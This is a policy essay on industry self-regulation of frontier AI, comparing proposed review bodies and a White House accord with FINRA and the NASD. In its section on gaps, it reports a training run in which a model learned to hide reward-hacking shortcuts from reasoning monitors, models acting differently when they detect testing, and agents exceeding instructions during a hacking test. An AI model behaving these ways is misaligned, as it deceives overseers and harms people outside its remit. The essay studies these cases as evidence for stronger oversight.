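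Thomas, then a law student at Harvard, wanted Congress to make every AI developer follow the same safety rules. He argued that a company that spends longer on safety tests releases its models later and loses customers, so every company has a reason to cut back. Anthropic had recently dropped a safety guarantee for new models because "competitors are blazing ahead", and OpenAI had shortened its testing before release. If the same rules bound every developer, he reasoned, none would lose customers by being careful.

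In his example, a model scores above a set threshold on a test of biological risk, so its developer must submit further safety test results before releasing it. If the developer releases it anyway, the SRO can suspend the model and impose fines with the force of federal law. If the SRO does nothing, the supervising agency could go to court itself, as the SEC can.

Others took up the idea within three months. In June, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal regulation, and Google's version used the FINRA structure under the name "FARO", according to Thomas's July article. Google also wanted the rules to cover foreign models. It proposed that, in the long run, each country test its own companies' models and accept other countries' approvals.

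On July 14 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published an essay calling for an American-led standards body. Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, reported that the body would examine frontier models before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the models became too dangerous. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body running by the end of the year.

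Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would be modeled on FINRA and report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan in July. Thomas thought the SEC was an awkward choice. It has more experience supervising SROs than any other agency, but it lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. He also complained that none of these proposals explained who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

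Meanwhile, the government was improvising. When Anthropic released a model called Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company disable it, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Both restrictions ended after informal negotiations. An executive order also set up a voluntary 30-day review in which companies could give national security agencies access to the models most capable of hacking before releasing them. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

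### A standards body without a supervisor

On September 15 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

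OpenAI has confirmed the joint work, but the details come from unnamed people familiar with the plan. The body is tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Its standards would cover testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. Nobody had yet set out what action it could take against a company that ignored them.

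The three companies had first wanted federal supervision, but that plan stalled because a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration. This was a large loss if DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty are right that an SRO investigates more when the government might step in.

### The White House accord

On September 29 the White House and six companies announced a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and one of Elon Musk's companies, named as xAI in September reports and as SpaceX in the White House's December statement.

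The companies promised to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give staff enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems. They also accepted outside evaluation and a board-level committee to review progress. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the "tremendous self-policing" he had seen from developers. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced any means of enforcing the commitments.

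Some oversight followed in early October, when Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of a task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It began work in mid-October and told developers to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

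The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the task force met the six companies. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. For the board review, the companies promise only that they "will aim to" have an independent committee meet by that date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

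These pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that they set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The dates also mean that an auditor could start work a month before the company has any minimum standards to audit. Because these standards are internal, each company may write the criteria its own auditor applies. The Standards Authority is supposed to certify auditors, but it may not exist when the companies hire them.

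### How the designs differ

The table compares the two most developed proposals with the reported plan and the accord.

| | Thomas's SRO, July version | Hassabis's standards body | Standards Authority | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Proposal | Proposal | Joint work confirmed, details only reported | Signed, first deadlines on December 31 |
| Who pays | Companies that supply computing power, through a levy | Mostly the industry | Not announced | Each company hires its own auditor |
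| Who sits on the board | Industry governors and a slightly larger number of independent ones | Eminent scientists | Not announced | No shared board; a committee of each company's own board |
| What it examines, and when | Models before deployment, including those for internal use, and developers' practices from training onward | Frontier models before release | Would set standards for tests before release and for incident reports | Model safety and internal controls, with no end date for audits |
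| Who can block a release | The SRO, when a model fails its tests | The body would vet models and could coordinate a slowdown | Not set out | Nobody, under the accord |
| Who supervises | A federal agency | The federal government | Nobody, as reported | A White House task force without penalties to impose |

Thomas changed his mind on several points between April and July. At first he wanted each developer to pay fees directly and have a seat on the board. By July he wanted to charge companies that supply computing power instead, and they would pass the fee on to their customers. That would spread the cost to foreign developers that run their models on American computers and make the SRO less dependent on any one developer.

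He also replaced the guaranteed seats with elected ones so that no single company could easily push through rules that suited it. As a political compromise, founding companies might keep their seats for a while. That transition would matter a good deal if three companies founded the body.

Thomas's plan would have the SRO's own staff audit developers and test models against common rules. The accord leaves much more to each company, including the choice of auditor. This matters because research on corporate fraud found that auditors who exposed a client often lost that client.

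### A government regulator instead

Congress could instead give the job to an ordinary government agency. Thomas wrote in April that there had been a few concrete proposals for such a regulator, but that most of the debate about AI had neglected the question.

A federal law looked unlikely that fall. Duball reported at the end of September that Trump still opposed federal legislation and that Congress was deadlocked. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had made the ideas in an earlier House AI report obsolete, and called consensus "elusive". State legislatures were acting instead, but mostly on narrower subjects such as chatbots and automated decisions.

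A California bill, SB-813, would take a middle course. As Thomas described it in April, a state commission would license private organizations to verify AI companies, and companies that passed could gain some protection from lawsuits. The companies would have no direct role in writing the standards. Thomas counted this as a weakness because outsiders would know less about the technology, though people worried about regulatory capture may like it. Companies could also choose not to take part.

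### The case for an industry-funded body

Supporters' most practical argument is that industry can pay AI engineers more than the government can. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, far more than the civil service pays. Hassabis wrote that most of the funding would probably have to come from industry "to attract world-class technical talent" and pay for the computing power that large-scale tests need. Fees can support a large regulator, as they do at FINRA, whose budget of about $1.3 billion is almost as large as the SEC's.

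The Nasdaq case qualifies this argument, because the NASD had expert staff and the trading records but still did not investigate the pricing convention. Good pay can attract people who understand a model's risks, but whether they can act on what they find depends on who controls the cases.

Another attraction of the FINRA model is that rules can change quickly. A minor FINRA rule change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. Thomas would let an AI body update its tests in the same way, so that it would not have to wait for Congress each time a new generation of models arrived.

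Thomas also expects competition to help with enforcement. Each rule costs some developers more than others, so at least one company should want the SRO to enforce it strictly against rivals. On Nasdaq, most dealers gained from the same practice and punished anyone who broke with it. AI developers may disagree more often than the dealers did, but they would share an interest in avoiding rules that are expensive for all of them.

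Thomas also argues that an AI body would be easier to watch than FINRA, because it might have a dozen members instead of more than 3,000. He notes that a fraudster such as Madoff could hide among thousands of brokers. Yet the New York Stock Exchange had only seven specialist firms to watch and let all of them break the rules for years. Thomas accepts that a small membership concentrates power, and he calls for independent board members and protection for whistleblowers.

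Thomas argues that a nonprofit board would be better insulated from the president than a government regulator. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so a government regulator may change direction with each administration. Under Thomas's plan, only the nonprofit's board could remove its members, who would serve staggered terms of more than four years.

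That fall, officials at the Commerce Department's center for testing AI models were asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which relied on unnamed sources. The center was called CAISI until the administration adopted "Super Intelligence" as its term for the technology. Thomas had wanted to build the supervising agency around this center. The news report supports his worry about political control, but it also suggests that the agency he wanted would be exposed to it.

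The voluntary approach also has defenders. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the accord "in many ways a positive step" but said it left questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters after the signing that "this is a start". The dates agreed in December give his claim some support, although a date for hiring an auditor is a modest advance.

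### The case against

Critics worry that the companies would control the body that is supposed to judge them. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and the former Meta executive Nick Clegg also criticized the idea that month, as Stan reported. Thomas replies that any regulator faces this danger, and that technology companies already influence policy through private lobbying, so an SRO would at least move some of that influence into a public process. This is a fair answer for a supervised SRO that has to publish its rules for comment, but it does not apply to the Standards Authority, which, as reported, has no supervisor.

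Smaller companies have a separate complaint. In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needed rules but said the dispute was about who would write them, who could take part and "whose interests the rules are protecting". The SEC Historical Society also used the word "cartel" to describe the trading privileges of the NASD's early members.

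Thomas thinks this risk is smaller in AI than among small stockbrokers. A frontier model costs billions of dollars in computing power, so the cost of following safety rules would rarely keep a newcomer out. Gomez asked about participation, though, and this argument mainly addresses cost. In Thomas's July design, foreign companies such as Canada's Cohere would have to obey the SRO's rules in the United States but would have no vote and no board seat.

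Deciding which companies qualify for membership raises a similar problem. Thomas would start with any company that maintains a model trained with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Only a handful of models met that threshold in July. He would have the supervising agency make any changes to the membership rule, because existing members could otherwise change it to suit themselves. The amount of computation used in training is also a poor guide to what a model can do, so he expects a test of capabilities to replace it eventually.

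A third group of critics wants consequences for companies that cause harm. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only "robust legal liability, regulation" and an end to the race that drives unsafe decisions would reduce the risks. Thomas doubts that lawsuits can do much about the worst cases, because a company that caused a catastrophe could not pay for the damage and so has little reason to consider the full cost beforehand. His argument is weaker for smaller harms, which a company can pay for, and he accepts that an SRO and liability could work together.

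Some influential people deny that there is much to regulate. Trump had dismissed warnings about AI risks as "hoaxes" before he announced the accord, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the idea of AI destroying humanity was "not grounded on science". Nvidia still signed the accord, which may indicate that it required little of its signatories.

### Why a binding body needs the government

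The Constitution limits how independent a private regulator can be. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress cannot give a private organization the power to make law on its own. An SRO can write a rule, but the rule has the force of law only if a government agency approves it. According to Thomas, some courts have indicated that the agency must also be able to change the rule. The same problem arises if only the SRO can enforce the rules, so the agency also needs the power to bring cases.

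Existing law gives federal agencies different powers over the rules of industry self-regulators. The SEC can rewrite the rules of the SROs it supervises, though it rarely does. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order the electricity grid's industry body to propose a standard on a given subject, but it cannot impose consequences if the proposal is inadequate. Thomas would combine the two approaches by letting the agency ask the AI body for a rule by a fixed date and write its own if the response fell short.

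The president's influence over the agency that oversees the SRO would limit the independence Thomas hopes to gain. The president could not dismiss the SRO's board, but could dismiss the head of the agency, which approves the SRO's rules and budget and can veto new board members. Thomas would restrict the agency to changes within the SRO's assigned subjects, require it to give reasons, and let courts settle disputes. A determined president could still delay approvals or decline to act on violations.

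The Standards Authority would avoid this problem because it would reportedly have no government supervisor. But it could bind only companies that agreed to join, and they could presumably leave. A developer outside it could release models sooner and take customers from members that waited for tests, which is what Thomas wanted an SRO to prevent.

Antitrust law is another obstacle. The twenty-four Nasdaq firms had to stop agreeing on quotes, and an agreement among AI developers to delay their models could also face an antitrust challenge, even if safety were the reason. Thomas wants Congress to exempt safety coordination. Until it does, he suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial capacity for national defense, to sponsor a voluntary agreement with protection from antitrust suits. The government could then buy AI only from developers that followed the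 approved standards. Developers that broke the standards would lose government sales, and no new law would be needed, but a developer with few government customers could decide to accept that loss.

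## What an AI review body would be likely to miss

No industry-funded AI review body has a record to judge yet, so any account of what one would miss is an inference from the history of securities regulation. Events at AI companies in 2025 and 2026 support some of these inferences better than others. The table lists six likely gaps, each with two grades. The securities grade reflects how clearly past cases show the gap, and the AI grade reflects how well recent evidence shows the same conditions at AI companies.

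| Likely gap | Securities evidence | AI evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Practices that all members share | Strong | Moderate |
| Conduct outside what developers submit | Moderate | Strong |
| Evidence that the developer selects | Strong | Moderate |
| No public record like stock quotes | Moderate | Moderate |
| Harm that victims cannot detect | Strong | Weak |
| Dependence on a few members | Moderate | Moderate |

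### Practices that all members share

Most Nasdaq dealers followed the even-eighths convention, so a regulator who compared one dealer with another would have seen nothing odd. A body that judged AI developers against each other would have the same blind spot. Suppose its staff give company i's safeguards a score of xᵢ and look into any company far below the average, x̄. If every company weakens its safeguards by the same amount c, the average falls by c too, and the gap that the staff are watching stays the same:

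(xᵢ − c) − (x̄ − c) = xᵢ − x̄.

AI companies have weaknesses in common, and a developer with all of them would look average. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, had seven outside experts grade nine companies on evidence gathered up to June 3. None had tested its flagship model in a human uplift trial, an experiment that measures how much a model helps people do something harmful. Almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. Companies also rarely put numbers on the danger levels that would trigger stronger safeguards.

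Some practices that AI developers share are worth keeping. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve developers with published safety policies. The first version, from 2024, found that every policy it examined used capability thresholds, levels of ability, such as being able to help someone develop a biological weapon, that call for extra precautions. A new review body could reasonably base the first draft of its rules on these common practices, but the draft would contain any faults the policies share.

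### An example: the pause pledges

Several leading developers had promised to pause if a model came close to a set danger threshold, whatever their competitors did. The Future of Life Institute reported that four of them had since weakened or dropped that promise, some citing competitors.

| Company | Framework in force in June 2026 | How the reviewers described the change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2 (April 2026) | From a pause on its own to "consideration" of one, depending on competitors |
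| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Can adjust its requirements in response to competitors |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | Effectively canceled the pause commitments in earlier versions |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 (April 2026) | Retreated from its pause commitments |

A review body could easily learn about these changes, because the companies publish their frameworks. Whether it opened an inquiry would depend on how its staff classified the changes.

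A review body could call the changes a breach if it had made the original pledges part of its rules, or if a company had reached a red line and carried on while its pledge was still in force, but the index describes companies rewriting their pledges. These were voluntary, and each company had written its own. A regulator normally enforces its own rules, so a company that had openly withdrawn a pledge would probably not have broken any.

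The staff could also accept the new wording as the standard. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google based their planned Standards Authority's rules on their current frameworks, a developer might comply by promising to pause only when its competitors did.

The staff could also decide that pausing is a commercial matter, since it affects who releases a model first. The NASD did something similar when it treated wide spreads as a business problem. Lawyers worried about antitrust law might encourage the staff to see pausing this way.

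A member-funded body would probably treat the changes as a standard or a commercial matter. Calling them a breach would mean ruling against four of its most important members at once, over promises they had already withdrawn. This is a guess about how people would behave under that pressure, and a body with an independent board and a strong supervisor might act differently.

Parallel conduct is not misconduct by itself. Each company may have concluded separately that pausing alone would only let a less careful rival take the lead, and it could be right. The Justice Department also accepted, in its order against the Nasdaq dealers, that parallel pricing alone proved nothing. To show misconduct, investigators would need evidence that the companies had agreed to weaken their pledges together, or that executives had overruled staff who thought the old pledge was still necessary. The index's key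 findings do not allege an agreement. Its publisher is not neutral about the policy, since it wants the companies to restore their unilateral pledges.

The Nasdaq comparison is also limited here, because the dealers hid their better prices from the public, while the AI companies changed their policies openly. A review body could even make the original pledges easier to keep. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing if well-funded developers in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. According to the Future of Life Institute, they have not defined what would trigger such a pause, what would end it or who would decide. A review body with authority over all the major American developers could settle some of these questions, though it would have no power over the Chinese developers.

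### Conduct outside what developers submit

NASD examiners could not inspect Allen Stanford's offshore bank, where the fraud took place. An AI review body that looked at models only shortly before release would also miss much of what a developer does. Under Google's proposal, companies would submit models up to thirty days before release, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

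Developers often start using their best models well before they would submit them for review. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) says that companies first use these models internally for weeks or months. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before it was publicly announced. If Anthropic had submitted the model for review thirty days before the announcement, its staff would already have had access for at least twelve days.

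*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists three dangers in this period: misuse by insiders, theft of the model, and harmful actions by the AI system. The AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government, raised a similar concern in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). It wrote that risks were now emerging earlier, during development, and that progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage them.

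Outside testing does not reliably cover internal use. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders finished testing its model only after a period of broad internal use. No other company disclosed when outside testing took place relative to internal use, so the others may have done better or worse. Anthropic's compliance framework applies mainly to models it releases, and the company was still developing a separate process for some internal uses.

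Training is even harder to see from outside. In October 2026 Google disclosed an error that no one outside the company could have found. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating, such as a shortcut that earns a good score without doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explained that Google had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning, so the model could avoid the penalty by not mentioning a shortcut.

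Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. Yet signs of shortcuts in its answers rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the answers rose in proportion to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were about 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, the model's references to shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

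Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was cheating much less. The training run was also small and not part of any production model, so Google would have had no reason to submit it for review before a release. Google deserves credit for publishing the result, but a reviewer who examined only finished models would not have learned of the error otherwise.

The AI evidence for this gap is strong because it comes largely from the developers. The size of the gap would depend on the review body's design, and Thomas's July proposal would narrow it considerably by covering training and internal use.

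### Evidence that the developer selects

Bernard Madoff's firm showed an NASD examiner only the bank account of its genuine business, so the examiner could check every figure he received and still miss the fraud. An AI developer could create the same problem without lying. Suppose it runs ten safety tests, gets worrying results on two and submits only the other eight. A reviewer who repeats those eight tests will find that the developer reported them accurately, but won't learn about the two worrying results.

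AI companies currently have a great deal of control over what outsiders see. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged that it could not verify companies' claims and had to assume that their official reports were truthful. One of its reviewers noted that Anthropic had no independent audit, although its framework includes commitments to third-party audits. Another found that Google DeepMind had no formal audit. Outside experts test some models before release, but both OpenAI and Google DeepMind have offered them payment, and even an honest tester who hopes for more work has a reason to soften criticism.

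Google's three main chapters on misuse cover chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cybersecurity; and harmful manipulation. The chapters total 34 pages, and each has a section of about a page on outside testing. In these sections, readers see Google's selection and summary of what the testers found. A short account can still describe a thorough test, and Google publishes far more than most developers.

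California's frontier AI law, SB 53, builds on this kind of disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence behind them, and gives government bodies the power to check. The paper argues that California will need to strengthen its system of outside evaluation for the checking to work.

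Some models can also recognize that they are being tested and may then behave differently, so even complete and honestly reported test results may not show how they behave in ordinary use.

The AI grade is only moderate because it is well documented that developers control the evidence, but not that they have used this control to deceive a reviewer. Madoff had a fraud to conceal, whereas a developer might leave out a test because it was badly designed or because publishing the result would help someone build a weapon.

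### No public record like stock quotes

Christie and Schultz found the even-eighths convention in Nasdaq's stored quotes. Outsiders have no comparable record of what happens inside an AI company, such as which training runs went wrong or when managers overruled a safety team. They depend largely on documents that companies decide to write.

A model card describes a model's abilities, limits and safety testing, but companies do not always publish one on time. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. Google had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to disclose such information, and had made a similar commitment under a G7 code of conduct. A spokesperson said that the model had undergone testing before release. This may well have been true, but without a model card the public had little to check it against.

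Researchers have tried to measure how open companies are. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* gives Google a point for naming the program that collects web pages and explaining how websites can opt out. Such scores are useful for measuring how much a company has disclosed, but they cannot show whether it followed its own safety rules.

Employees could reveal some of what a review body would miss, as they did in many of the corporate frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied. Of the nine companies in the index, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers also criticized Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Even the best policies scored at or near zero on parts of how reports are handled, including standards for investigating them.

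Anyone can question a released model and look for dangerous behavior, whereas the economists Christie and Schultz could only study prices after the fact. The public can also compare successive versions of a safety framework, which is how the weaker pause pledges came to light. But outsiders can't easily learn what the company knew and when. The SEC had to subpoena tapes and internal memos to find that out about the NASD.

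### Harm that victims cannot detect

Investors could lose money to the pricing convention without knowing anything was wrong. Regulators who wait for complaints will miss almost all harm of this kind.

Some people harmed by AI know it. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over deaths they blame on chatbots, and a review body could read those lawsuits. In other cases, it is harder to tell whether AI played a part. Reporters asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the company's model had played a part in an American strike on a school in Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children. According to the Future of Life Institute, he conceded that he didn't know how the military had used the system. If the developer can't tell, the families have very little chance of finding out.

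People can also encounter an AI system without knowing it is there. In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had gone beyond their instructions during one of its hacking tests and taken sustained action against real people. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes this as one of several such incidents across the sector. Someone affected might notice strange activity on a computer but would have trouble tracing it to a particular model or test. The institute disclosed the incident itself and paused its riskiest tests while it tightened security.

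Near misses leave no victims. A company that skips a test for biological risk takes the same gamble whether or not anyone later misuses the model, but if nobody does, there is nobody to complain. Securities fraud is only a loose comparison, because in most of the cases in this history somebody had already lost money.

Of the six gaps, this one has the weakest evidence from AI. That evidence consists of a few incidents and reasoning about risks that have not yet caused harm. Undetected harm is also hard to count.

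### Dependence on a few members

An AI review body could easily depend on a few members for its income, as the NSX exchange depended on one. If three developers split its costs equally and one leaves, the body loses a third of its income unless each of the others pays 50% more. The staff could have this in mind even if no member threatened to leave.

The Council on Foreign Relations article, by two former government AI officials and a colleague, compares industry funding with credit ratings, where bond issuers pay the agencies that rate their bonds. Public trust in that arrangement suffered badly in the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison is a warning about incentives and doesn't show that AI evaluators have softened their findings.

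Access may matter more than money. The same article says that outside testers now get access to models at each company's discretion, one release at a time and under a non-disclosure agreement. A tester who upsets a developer could lose access to the next model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains that the British institute, though publicly funded, also has no legal power to make companies share their models. In September 2026 the White House asked leading American developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Access resumed after 17 days. The pressure came from a government rather than from the companies, but the institute had no right of access to enforce.

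Experienced staff are scarce too, and many of them work for the developers. Of the 18 people who wrote or advised on Ziosi and colleagues' report on California's law, one had moved to Anthropic and another to OpenAI by the time it came out. This suggests that developers often want to hire the people qualified to oversee them, though it isn't evidence that either person went easy on AI companies. More hopefully, Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the British institute has recruited top technical staff despite paying less than the private sector.

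As the specialist and Madoff cases suggest, industry funding makes leniency more tempting, but a review body could fail for plenty of other reasons.

### Where the comparison with securities breaks down

Misconduct is harder to define in AI. Even developers that publish a figure for the harm they want to prevent disagree about how much harm counts:

| Source | Harm that counts as catastrophic or severe |
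|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Anthropic's compliance framework | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage |
| OpenAI | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Google DeepMind | No figure |

A risk that Anthropic has to address under its compliance framework could fall far below the level set in OpenAI's. There is also "no settled science of frontier assessment", according to the Council on Foreign Relations article, partly because models outgrow the tests and change after they are certified. Government institutes finished their first joint guidance on testing only in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*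 (2026). *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) found little independent guidance even on how a developer should specify its model's intended behavior, and lists eight open problems.

A review body might therefore overlook a dangerous practice because people had not yet agreed that it was wrong, not because of its members' influence. But this differs less from the Nasdaq case than it seems. Avoiding odd eighths did not break any particular NASD rule either, and the NASD could have investigated the harassment without deciding what the right spread was. An AI review body could likewise investigate a false statement about testing before anyone agreed on the best test.

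Competition may help an AI review body, as Thomas expects. An AI company might win customers by showing that a rival's model was unsafe, so it has a reason to report a rival that breaks a rule. It has much less reason to report a practice it also follows. Rivals may also report selectively. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, warns against locking in a system that benefits a few incumbents. The NASD was most energetic when established market makers complained about newer firms.

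An AI body would not be the only examiner, either. The international network that produced the testing guidance has ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that Britain's AI Security Institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. If it found a serious flaw in a model that the industry's own body had approved, the disagreement would show that something had gone wrong. But the institutes can provide this check only while they have access to models, and the British institute is not trying to impose requirements on developers.

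AI developers should also be easier to watch than Nasdaq's more than 500 market makers, because there are fewer of them. The Future of Life Institute used public documents and a 35-question survey to examine each of nine companies in some detail. But four of the nine did not answer the survey, and the institute could not make them.

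## Safeguards, what each would catch, and what it costs

Reforming an AI review body would help most at the stage where cases are getting stuck. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the body receives a signal of 80% of its members' misconduct, opens an inquiry into 30% of what it hears about, makes a finding in 60% of those inquiries and imposes a sanction after 70% of its findings. The share of misconduct it punishes is

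0.8 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.7 ≈ 0.10.

The main problem here, as at the NASD, is that staff open too few inquiries. If a more independent board let them open twice as many, the body would punish 20% of misconduct.

If signals reach the body for only 10% of misconduct, it punishes 1.3% of all misconduct, and the same reform raises that to 2.5%. Even a body that pursued every signal and punished every offender it identified would miss the 90% of misconduct it never heard about.

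A separate enforcer that catches 20% of misconduct through its own work helps in both situations. In the first, the combined rate is

1 − (1 − 0.10)(1 − 0.20) = 0.28.

| | Signals for 80% of misconduct | Signals for 10% of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No reform | 10% punished | 1.3% punished |
| Twice as many inquiries | 20% | 2.5% |
| Separate enforcer, no other reform | 28% | 21% |

The formula assumes that the cases the body misses are no harder than others for the enforcer to catch. If the enforcer relied on the body for its information, neither could punish misconduct the body had not heard about.

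An AI review body would probably face both problems. When a company weakens its pause pledge, anyone can read the change, but the body's staff might not open an inquiry. An error in a training run may not be visible to anyone outside the company. The table matches nine safeguards to the gaps they would narrow.

| Safeguard | Gap it would narrow | Stage it helps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records in a fixed form, open to researchers | No public record; practices all members share | Signal | Could expose trade secrets and dangerous test results |
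| Protected reporting channels for staff | Conduct outside what developers submit; harm victims cannot detect | Signal | Time spent on mistaken reports |
| Power to examine training and internal use | Conduct outside what developers submit; evidence the developer selects | Signal and finding | Delay, expensive staff, security risks |
| Auditors assigned at random and paid centrally | Evidence the developer selects | Signal and finding | Auditors must learn an unfamiliar company |
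| Investigators who need no member's consent | Practices all members share | Inquiry | Less advice from industry |
| Independent board majority | Practices all members share; dependence on a few members | Inquiry and sanction | Less industry expertise |
| A levy that no member can withhold | Dependence on a few members | Inquiry and sanction | Higher prices for computing power |
| A supervisor with its own powers | Practices all members share; dependence on a few members | All four, if it has its own information | Political pressure, duplicated work |
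| Published findings and reasons | No public record | Inquiry and sanction | Could reveal flaws before anyone fixes them |

### Getting more signals

Christie and Schultz could study Nasdaq because databases stored its quotes in machine-readable form. An AI review body could similarly ask developers to register every safety test before running it, then report the result or explain why they abandoned the test. If a company ran ten tests and reported eight, the register would show two without results. Companies could also report incidents, large training runs and decisions to overrule a safety team in the same form. Researchers could then look for weaknesses that all the companies shared. Three academics used FINRA's public records on brokers to document repeat offending, which suggests that such access can be productive.

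Publishing an AI company's test results is riskier than publishing old stock quotes was, because the results could help someone build a weapon. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that a body with early access to every leading developer's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. It also warns that too much caution could leave dangerous capabilities unexamined until an adversary found them. One compromise would be to publish the list of tests and let vetted researchers read the sensitive results at a secure site. The register could still fail because developers would fill it in themselves, and a company could leave out a worrying test by calling it informal.

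Employees would be more likely than outsiders to know about such a test, but the research on corporate fraud found that those who speak up often damage their careers. According to Duball, The New York Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before a hack involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If the report is right, a channel to an outside body might have let staff take those concerns further.

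A review body could accept confidential reports and ban retaliation as a condition of membership. Thomas would also have each developer name safety officers, who would form a cross-company committee with direct access to the body's board. Officers who approve safety tests might need a license from the body. A license would make them personally accountable and give them a credential they could take to another employer, but they would still depend on their current employer for their salary.

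Some reports would be mistaken or come from people with a grudge, and staff would spend time sorting them. Managers who feared leaks might also tell fewer colleagues about a problem. A reporting channel achieves nothing if nobody follows up, as the NASD's handling of the warnings about Allen Stanford showed.

Examiners can use reports and records to decide where to look, but they also need the right to inspect a developer's work directly. Under Thomas's plan, they could audit a developer's choice of training data, its training runs and its monitoring after release. To be useful, this power should let examiners choose which runs to inspect and repeat some tests on the model themselves. Madoff's examiners were in his office but still relied on documents he had picked. FINRA learned much more about Stanford's business once its examiners arrived at his branches unannounced.

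Examining internal models would slow developers down. If a review took thirty days, a company's engineers would wait a month for a tool they can now use immediately, while competitors outside the system would not. Giving examiners access to unreleased models would also increase the risk of leaks. A team of fifty engineers would cost $50 million a year, excluding computing power, at Thomas's estimate of $1 million a year for a good AI engineer. A body could limit these problems by examining only the most capable models and a random sample of training runs. It would need a legal right of access, because a company could withdraw its permission when the findings became awkward.

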